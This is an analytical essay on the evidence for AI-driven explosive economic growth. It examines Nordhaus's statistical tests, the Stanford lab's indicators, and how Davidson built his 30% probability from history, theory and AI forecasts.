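This share fits the AI-labour adjustment best of all the official figures. But it was already rising well before modern AI, and Nordhaus did not claim to understand why. Some of the economists he cites attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors. The data for 2026 suggest another possible cause. Over the year to the third quarter, labour costs per unit of output rose by 2.4%, while consumer prices rose by about 3.5%. If businesses' own prices rose at a similar rate, they would have kept more of each dollar of sales without replacing any workers.

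The size of the revisions also matters. In its previous release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter figure is higher, at 53.0%, but is still the record low, so the bureau must have raised its second-quarter estimate by at least 0.2 points, about half of Nordhaus's yearly trend.

At that rate, capital's share would rise from 47% to 80% in about 70 years, or by 2097, so newer data have hardly changed his date. To reach 80% by 2060, the share would have to rise by about one point a year, twice as fast as the trend.

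A straight-line projection is a poor guide to how quickly this could happen, though, because it assumes that AI will replace workers no faster than earlier technology did. In Nordhaus's model, the speed depends on the elasticity and on the growth of effective capital, which counts a computer that is twice as fast as two computers. The formula is

capital's share / labour's share ∝ (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1) / σ)

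where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 1.25, a rise in capital's share from 47% to 80% requires effective capital per worker to grow about 1,900-fold. With σ at 2, it needs to grow only 20-fold. If effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, these increases take 79 and 32 years, which puts the date at about 2105 or 2058. The calculation treats all capital as information capital, so the dates themselves mean little, but it shows how much depends on an elasticity that the tests could not pin down.

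### An investment boom without faster output

The most thorough update of Nordhaus's tests is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. It follows 12 US indicators and classifies each as strong, mild, neutral or contradictory evidence of AI-driven economic transformation. In July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

| What the indicators measure | Indicator | Evidence |
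|---|---|---|
| Output and efficiency | Output growth | Neutral |
| | Growth of output per hour | Neutral |
| | Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Information capital | Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| | Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| | Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Energy | Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
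| | Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Income and interest | Capital's share of income | Strong |
| | Real interest rates | Mild |
| Supply chains | Capital's share in electronics | Neutral |
| | Highest capital share in any industry | Neutral |

Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises when an economy gets more from the same inputs.

All three indicators of information capital are positive, but none of the three indicators of output and efficiency are. This is the pattern to expect from an investment boom that has not yet made the economy much more productive, whether or not it eventually will.

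Investment affects GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose companies increase their spending on data centres by 1% of GDP, buy everything from domestic producers and cut no other spending. GDP growth is a percentage point higher that year because building data centres counts as output. If spending then stays at that level, it adds nothing to growth the following year. To keep adding a point to growth, investment would have to rise by another 1% of GDP every year.

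The effect on what the economy can produce is much smaller at first. If the new equipment yields 15% of its cost each year, each year of extra spending adds 0.15% to potential output, minus the losses as equipment wears out and chips soon become obsolete. AI investment can raise a growth forecast, as it did the IMF's for 2026, even if the data centres replace no workers.

The two "strong" results are also weaker than the label suggests. The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, but compares recent values with a range centred on the trend's level in 2010. A value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. An indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually pass both thresholds. The lab chose this rule because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. But it describes both strong indicators as continuing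 their historical upward trends, which is different from a break that began with AI.

If the 12 indicators were independent and had stayed around their 2010 levels, two or three on average would reach the 80th percentile by chance, and six or more would do so about 2% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but continuing trends explain much of it, and several indicators overlap.

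The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, including the one for capital relative to output. It argues that automation could lower this ratio by making each unit of capital produce more, whereas Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise. They disagree partly because capital can be counted in different ways. If capital's share doubles from 40% to 80% in Nordhaus's simulated economy, effective capital rises 32-fold relative to output, but a plain count of machines eventually falls relative to output because each machine becomes so much more productive. Official statistics adjust for quality imperfectly, so dropping the test was sensible.

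### From using AI to producing more

Aggregate data might lag behind what AI is already doing inside companies. Software is a good place to check for these effects because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

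The bottleneck model can produce a gap of this size. Suppose coding and the other work behind a release, such as design and testing, combine with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If coding rises 2.8-fold and the other work stays the same, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56%, which shows why a large gain in one task can barely affect GDP. The 36% share is inferred from the 30% rise, not measured, and companies may reorganize the other work over time. The flat downloads also suggest that people may have little use for 30% more software, which would be a further limit.

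AI research is the most important case for the feedback loop, and most of the evidence on it comes from AI companies. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure. Both figures measure how much of the work AI does rather than how much faster the research goes.

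For the loop to speed up by itself, better AI has to accelerate research by more than the growing difficulty of further improvements slows it down. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Software then improves at a rate proportional to

(software efficiency)^(λ + φ − 1)

where λ again measures how much extra researchers speed up research and φ how existing progress affects further progress. Growth accelerates if λ and φ add up to more than one. At the φ of 0.85 estimated for machine-learning software, a λ above 0.15 is enough. If experiments need more chips as well as more researchers, λ could be much lower than it looks. Evidence on this would have to compare the speed of progress before and after AI took over the work, with the amount of computing held constant. A high percentage of AI-written code can't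 provide it.

### What flat growth implies about 2030 and 2060

Ordinary growth today is strong evidence against forecasts in which the explosion has already begun. It's much weaker evidence about later decades, because an economy heading for explosive growth in 2060 could look almost normal now.

The table illustrates this with hypothetical paths in which world growth starts at 3% in 2026 and rises by the same proportion every year until it reaches 30%.

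| Year growth reaches 30% | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.3% | 9.5% | 30% |
| 2040 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| 2060 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 2100 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.4% |

Suppose growth in 2028 is 3%, and ordinary shocks typically move it by about one percentage point. The odds of the 2030 path against steady 3% growth would then fall almost to zero, the odds of the 2040 path would halve, and the odds of the 2060 path would fall by only about 9%.

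Nordhaus gives a similar example for consumer spending. If consumers switch readily to goods that are getting cheaper, the sectors where productivity grows fastest take up a growing share of their budgets, which raises overall growth. In his example, computers start with 2% of spending, their price falls by 10% a year relative to other goods, and the elasticity is 1.25. After ten years their share has reached 2.6%, almost exactly as happened in the United States, but consumption growth has risen only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year, a change too small to detect in annual data. For a dozen industries with reliable data, which make up about a third of GDP, he found that shifts in spending had reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

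The real path may also be less smooth than those in the table. Growth could jump once AI workers become cheap enough to use widely, with few signs in GDP beforehand. We could then infer little from current aggregates, even about the 2030s. The jump would still take time, because it requires building chips, power stations and robots, and that buildup should appear in investment and electricity data before it appears in output.

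### How large a first sign would have to be

One year of high productivity growth, such as the 3.2% the US recorded in 2024, is not enough to show that AI is replacing labour. As a rough guide, suppose annual growth varies independently from year to year around its long-run average of 2.2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Growth would then exceed 3.8% in about one year in twenty through ordinary variation. The equivalent threshold is about 3.2% for a three-year average and 2.9% for a five-year average. Growth averaged 2.5% from 2023 to 2025, well below the three-year threshold.

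Those thresholds are probably too low, because fast and slow years tend to come in runs. If years were independent, twelve years averaging 1.5%, as happened between 2007 and 2019, would be very unlikely. Growth of around 4% a year for three years would be much harder to explain as an ordinary good spell. It would still be far from explosive, and part of it could come from a recovery from a recession, for example.

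The combination of changes matters more than any single number. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, output and productivity would both grow faster, and would continue to do so after AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP. Capital's share of income would also rise by a percentage point or more a year, well above its past trend and the usual data revisions. Real wages are a less reliable guide, because they accelerate in Nordhaus's model, where workers remain useful alongside machines, but could fall if machines could do everything.

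The Stanford lab's indicator for electronics comes closest to measuring this mechanism directly. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to capital rather than workers across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without paid human work at any stage, and labour would be fully accumulable. High profits could also raise the figure, so a rise would be convincing evidence of automation only if human work per unit of output also fell in the industries that make chips, robots and their parts. In July 2026 the indicator was flat or slightly falling.

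## How was the history turned into probabilities, and which steps were judgement?

Today's economic data reveal little about growth in 2060 or 2090, so a probability of explosive growth by 2100 has to draw on history, theory and forecasts of AI. Davidson combined all three in 2021 and arrived at about 30%. His published working shows the contribution of each part, and the historical curve's was surprisingly small.

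### From two records to the ignorance story

Davidson calls the forecast based on steady frontier growth the "standard story" and the forecast based on 12,000 years of gross world product the "explosive growth story". The standard story is broad enough to include both a marked slowdown and a rise to 4% a year. His third option, the "ignorance story", doesn't depend on any growth model. Growth has increased greatly in the past and nobody fully understands why, so a forecaster shouldn't rule out another increase.

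He found none of the objections to the explosive growth story wholly convincing, but together they moved him towards the ignorance story. The objections included that the ancient data are poor, that GWP has grown slowly since 1960, and that no part of the economy seemed to be heading for explosive growth. He argues that anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth must reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do when we know so little.

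The argument is only against ruling out explosive growth, so it is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%.

Davidson later chose 2% as the probability of explosive growth without AI that can replace workers, though he thought 5–10% could also be reasonable. The 2% covers unknown causes as well as technologies such as brain emulation, which would run copies of human minds on computers. It is close to the 1% from counting past jumps in growth by the year, and far below the 33% from counting them by doublings of output.

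### Correcting the curve for slow growth

Davidson also tried to fix the historical projection. Roodman's model predicts that the economy will return to the curve after a slow spell. Davidson's "growth multiplier" model starts from the actual growth rate instead.

The model splits history into periods in which GWP grew 1.6-fold, then divides each period's growth rate by the previous period's to get a multiplier. If growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5. To project forward, the model picks a past multiplier at random, applies it to the current growth rate and repeats.

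In the historical data, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time gross world product doubled. If that pattern continued, an economy growing at 3.5% a year would pass 30% after seven more doublings, or about 65 years.

| Chance of explosive growth | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2034 | by 2036 |
| 50% | by 2043 | by 2093 |
| 70% | by 2050 | by 2200 |
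| 90% | by 2065 | not reached |

Starting from actual growth and giving more weight to recent data delays the median by fifty years. About 15% of the simulated paths never explode. Davidson thinks this model is closer than Roodman's to a reasonable outside view, if the basic ideas of the explosive growth story are correct, but he says he doesn't take the precise numbers seriously.

The later dates depend heavily on how quickly the model discounts old data. A discount of 0.9 means that an observation counts for 10% less each time GWP halves going back in time.

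| Discount | Weight of 1820, compared with 2000 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay to the median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 49% | 4 |
| 0.9 (preferred) | 53% | 23% | 10 |
| 0.85 | 38% | 10% | 21 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% | 46 |
| 0.75 | 12% | 0.6% | 89 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.1% | 190 |

Davidson calls discounts of 0.8 and below unreasonable, because they base a forecast for many decades overwhelmingly on the last fifty years. This is a sensible judgement about which data are relevant, but no measurement supports the cut-off. Someone who thinks the demographic transition made the older data obsolete would choose a much steeper discount. Davidson says his own discount may be an "unhappy compromise" that gives too much weight to ancient data if labour stays scarce, and too little if AI makes labour accumulable again.

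He also chose to measure changes in growth as ratios. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is then tenfold, and the model allows another tenfold rise, from 3% to 30%. If he had used percentage points, an equal change would take growth from 3% to 5.7%. He justifies ratios by analogy with Roodman's model, but acknowledges that they bring explosive growth much closer. Benjamin Jones later objected to tenfold comparisons for the same reason.

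### How the 30% is calculated

Davidson calculates his final probability from the chance that AI will be able to replace workers in time and the chance that growth would then explode. He doesn't use any of these projected dates in the calculation.

For the first part, he asks when developers will build a "virtual worker", an AI system that can do any task a top-quality human could do remotely. He sets a deadline of 2080, because growth takes a few decades to reach 30% in many of the models he studied. He considers this cautious and expects the actual delay to be years rather than decades. He averages three forecasts.

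| Forecast | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, based on the cost of computing | 50% | 0.7 |
| A 2017 survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's own, based on earlier technologies | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%. He adjusted Cotra's forecast to get the 50% in the first row. Her best guess was 70%, with a low estimate of 40% and a high estimate of 90%.

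The 45% in the second row is an average of the answers to two survey questions. Researchers asked some participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers implied a probability of about 60% by 2080. Researchers asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their answers implied about 30%. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the wording alone moved the probability by about 30 points.

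For the second part, Davidson gives an 80% chance that AI able to replace workers would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth. He started from the 80% weight he gives to theories in which new ideas drive growth. He raised this to 90% because many other theories have the same implication, then returned it to 80% in case no existing theory works once machines replace people. He also gives a 25% chance that an unexpected bottleneck would prevent the explosion. Together,

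chance of explosive growth, given AI that replaces workers = 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The full calculation adds the small chance of explosive growth without such AI:

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 28%

He extends the same method to the other outcomes. If a bottleneck stops the explosion, for example, he gives an 80% chance that growth will already have passed 5%. In this part of his report, he defines the outcomes by growth in average world income rather than GWP.

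| Outcome by 2100 | Calculated from his inputs | His rounded figure |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive: above 30% a year for more than ten years | 28% | 30% |
| Faster: above 5% a year for more than twenty years, without an explosion | 7% | 8% |
| Steady: 1.5% to 5% a year on average | 25% | 25% |
| Stagnating: below 1.5% a year on average | 40% | 40% |

Stagnation is therefore the most likely of the four. Davidson gives it such a high probability mostly because he expects slower population growth to reduce the flow of new ideas if AI doesn't take over research. In his shorter summary, he gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years.

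All four probabilities are conditional on civilisation not collapsing, as Davidson confirmed when a reader asked. Someone who thinks collapse is a real possibility should lower each of them.

### What the multiplication can and can't show

Davidson presents 30% as tentative and says that on another day he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60%. In his main conclusion he is more cautious and says only that the probability is above 10%, because he puts more than 30% on sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time and more than one-third on explosive growth if it does.

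The table applies both the one-third floor and his 60% best guess to the range of AI forecasts he cites.

| Chance of human-level AI by 2080 | With the floor of one-third | With the best guess of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Davidson's earlier forecast) | 5% | 9% |
| 45% (his weighted average) | 15% | 27% |
| 70% (Cotra's best guess) | 23% | 42% |

The 5% to 23% range in the middle column is only illustrative. One-third is a lower bound, so multiplying by it does not give a best estimate. The AI forecasts also define human-level AI differently. Davidson's earlier forecast covers only cognitive tasks, for instance, while the survey asked about every task. The calculation also uses the same chance of explosive growth whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2079, although an early arrival would leave much more time to overcome obstacles.

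All three AI forecasts also predate ChatGPT. If rapid progress since then has made AI that can replace workers much more likely by 2080, the first factor should rise toward 100%. The answer would then approach the second factor, which is at least one-third and about 60% on his best guess. Better AI forecasts would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in the second factor, which has the least research behind it.

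History affects Davidson's probability mainly through the 80% weight he gives to theories in which ideas drive growth. He favours those theories partly because they explain the long acceleration of growth, but that evidence is contested. A commenter on his post, who had worked with Garfinkel, tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data for a master's thesis and found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation instead of growth that rose with population. The commenter warned that much of the work had been rushed. Cutting the 80% weight to 40% would lower Davidson's probability of explosive growth from 28% to about 15%.

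The calculation also depends heavily on Cotra's forecast, which supplies 35 of the 44 points in the weighted average. So Davidson's 30% can't count as independent support for her view, even though his project began as a check on it.

### What growth economists expected

The main evidence against such a high probability is that growth economists seem to give explosive growth almost no chance. Davidson relies on a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018. Thirteen experts, nominated by their peers, estimated average annual growth in world income per person until 2100. Three of them were among the ten economists ranked highest, across all fields, in a database of research papers.

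The experts' combined estimates fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. None of them thought there was more than a 10% chance of average growth above 6%. Davidson calls the survey the most compelling evidence for the standard story.

He also sees several limits:

- The experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average, where five meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it.
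- They saw growth data for 1900 to 2000, but nothing about the longer acceleration or about AI.
- The survey asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, so the experts had no chance to describe outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.
- People asked for such ranges usually make them too narrow, despite the warnings about overconfidence that these experts received.

Another problem is that the survey asked about average growth, so an expert could expect a decade of explosive growth at the end of the century and still give an average below 6%. For example, seventy years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30% growth would average only 5.1% a year. The fitted normal distribution gives about a 1 in 300 chance of an average of at least 5.1%. That chance is small but far larger than the chance of a 30% average, which would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean.

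Even the 1 in 300 depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Respondents gave five percentiles between the 10th and the 90th, which provide almost no information about events with a probability of 1%. A distribution with fatter tails could fit the same answers and make explosive growth much more likely. The survey is good evidence that growth economists expected about 2% growth, but only weak evidence of how unlikely they thought a radical change was.

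Their formal models don't fill this gap. One common approach treats growth as

growth rate = long-run average + temporary deviation

The model's long-run average growth rate is constant, so it can generate good and bad decades but not a lasting acceleration. Another approach projects labour, capital and technology separately, but usually assumes that technology in the richest countries improves at its recent average rate. Both approaches nearly rule out explosive growth before the modeller looks at any data. Davidson found that the published projections to 2100 used only data from after 1900, and often only from after 1950.

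He lists why experts give low probabilities as a question for further research. To answer it, a survey would have to present the arguments about AI, ask directly about 30% growth and let the experts explain their answers.

### Roodman's argument from fat tails

Roodman suggested another way to use the history when he debated Garfinkel. His hyperbolic model has fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are unlikely but still probable enough to affect the average greatly. The tails are so fat that the model's expected future output is infinite. He argued that giving this model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast of stagnation makes the combined expectation infinite too.

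The arithmetic is simple. If p is the probability that the hyperbolic model is right,

expected output = p × output in the hyperbolic model + (1 − p) × output in the conventional forecast

Suppose the conventional forecast is that output grows fivefold by 2100, and the probability p of the hyperbolic path is 1%. If that path ends at a physical limit of 10,000 times today's output, expected output is about 105 times today's, and the hyperbolic path accounts for 95% of it. If the path has no limit, expected output is infinite.

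This shows why someone preparing for the future might pay attention to an unlikely scenario. It doesn't help estimate how unlikely the scenario is, because the expectation is infinite even if p is one in a billion. The fivefold increase also remains the most likely outcome, with a 99% chance if p is 1%.

The result also depends on the model's prediction of infinite output, which is the part Roodman trusts least because he reads it as a sign that the model has stopped working. If output is capped at 100 times today's level, expected output is only about six times today's, and the hyperbolic scenario accounts for less than a fifth of it. The size of the cap therefore affects the result more than the 12,000 years of data, which can't be used to determine where the cap lies.

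The same method can produce the opposite conclusion. In Roodman's simulation with natural resources, output eventually falls to zero. Giving this scenario a tiny weight barely lowers average output, because output can't go below zero. But someone interested in growth rates might average the logarithm of output, which is minus infinity when output is zero. Even a tiny weight on collapse would then make the average minus infinity if all other outcomes were finite. If explosion and collapse each had a small weight, the average would be undefined.

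### Checking the choices one by one

The analysts made six choices that strongly affect the conclusion. For each choice, the table shows whether the reason for it came from evidence outside the output series it was meant to correct, whether that evidence determined how large the change should be, and whether the analyst applied the same reasoning where it would have had the opposite effect.

| Choice | Effect on explosive growth | Outside evidence? | Size determined? | Same standard in the other direction? |
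|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 10,000 BCE instead of 1 million BCE | 6 to 13 years later | Yes, the origin of language | No | No, later breaks did not shorten the series |
| Use one recent figure per decade | 19 to 26 years earlier | Partly, the existence of business cycles | No | No, longer fast and slow spells remained |
| Use GWP instead of frontier income | Much more likely | No, the choice depends on the question | No | Partly, Davidson gives weight to both |
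| Demographic adjustment | Less likely | Yes, birth rates | No, it depends on how hard ideas are to find | Partly, it gets more certainty than its evidence supports |
| AI-labour adjustment | More likely | Partly, growth theory and AI forecasts | No, it depends on costs and remaining human tasks | Partly, Davidson discounts it for the chance that AI arrives too late |
| Discount for bottlenecks | Less likely, by a quarter | Little | No | Partly, he mostly flags where his estimate may be too low |

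For every choice, the evidence supported a direction at best, and the analyst's judgement supplied the size.

The choice of start date was a judgement. Roodman leaves out the earliest data partly because language may have changed how ideas spread. By the same reasoning, an analyst could leave out everything before the demographic transition, which changed how output affects population. That would reverse the projection of explosive growth. According to Davidson, models of this kind that start in 1950 typically project slowing growth and an eventual plateau. The case for a longer series therefore has to be that AI might bring back the old feedback loop.

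Economists who start in 1900 leave out the acceleration between 1500 and 1900. Having better data is a good reason to prefer the recent record, but it doesn't show that the earlier acceleration is irrelevant to a forecast for 2100. The record since 1900 is not enough to judge whether the way growth works might change, because it hardly changed in that period.

**Spacing.** Using one figure per decade corrects for short booms and slumps, which moves the predicted date of explosive growth earlier. It does not correct for fast or slow spells that last for decades. Davidson found that correcting for these alone could move the date 30 to 50 years later.

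Data can't determine whether GWP or frontier income is the right series, because they measure different things. Since population can no longer drive the acceleration, a forecaster who expects ordinary human research to continue should give frontier income more weight than the GWP curve.

The demographic adjustment came after more than a century of falling birth rates, while the AI-labour adjustment is for a change that no economy has yet gone through. An analyst who adjusted only for changes already observed would make only the demographic one. Davidson's defence is that he gives the AI change a 45% chance by 2080, rather than assuming it will happen, and then considers whether it would have the expected effect.

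He makes less allowance for the possibility that the demographic explanation is wrong and that the acceleration could resume by itself. He judges explosive growth without AI to be only 2% likely, even though the explanation depends on disputed estimates of how hard ideas are to find. Raising the 2% to 10%, the top of the range he considers reasonable, would raise his overall probability from 28% to 32%.

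The 25% discount for bottlenecks is the least supported number in the calculation. If it were 75%, the probability of explosive growth would be about 10% instead of 28%. He says he would have put the chance of an explosion at 75% instead of 60% if he had estimated the effect of AI workers directly, so the discount may be too large. But if Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections are independent, together they imply a discount of about 76%, which would make 25% too small.

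### Who wanted the answer

One reason to check these judgements carefully is that Open Philanthropy, which employed Roodman, Davidson and Cotra, was already funding work on risks from advanced AI. Davidson explains that larger and earlier effects of AI would strengthen the case for that work. If economics had ruled out explosive growth this century, that would have undermined Cotra's forecast and one argument for the work.

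The people involved were also closely connected. Davidson thanks Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's leaders, for prompting the investigation, and Cotra for "extensive guidance and support throughout". Roodman reviewed a draft. Forecasts by Davidson and Cotra have 85% of the weight in the average that produced the 45%.

Davidson only had to find out whether economics ruled out Cotra's forecast, which is a low bar. He concluded that it did not, but he didn't claim that economics supports the forecast.

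There is also good evidence that these judgements were not simply motivated reasoning. Three of the six choices in the table made explosive growth later or less likely. Davidson gave 30% to an outcome similar to one Cotra had put at 80%, and he considers stagnation more likely than an explosion. He also published his code, his working and the range of his doubts.

He also linked to eight outside reviews, including those by two critics, Garfinkel and Benjamin Jones. The reviews aren't an endorsement, because only four of the reviewers saw the final version, the report had changed considerably since some of the others wrote their reviews, and the list includes only reviewers who gave permission.

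Economists have their own reasons to favour particular conclusions. Their methods were mostly designed for forecasts over a few decades and work best with recent, reliable data, in which growth looks constant. It would be wrong to dismiss the 2% forecast because it suits those methods, or the 30% probability because it suits a funder.

In both cases, the doubtful inputs can be tested by changing them and recalculating. A sceptic and an enthusiast could reach very different probabilities of explosive growth without changing the historical data. A sceptic who kept Davidson's 45% for AI, but lowered the trust placed in the growth theories from 80% to 50% and raised the chance of a bottleneck from 25% to 75%, would get about 7%. An enthusiast who put AI, the growth theories and the absence of a bottleneck at 90% each would get 73%.
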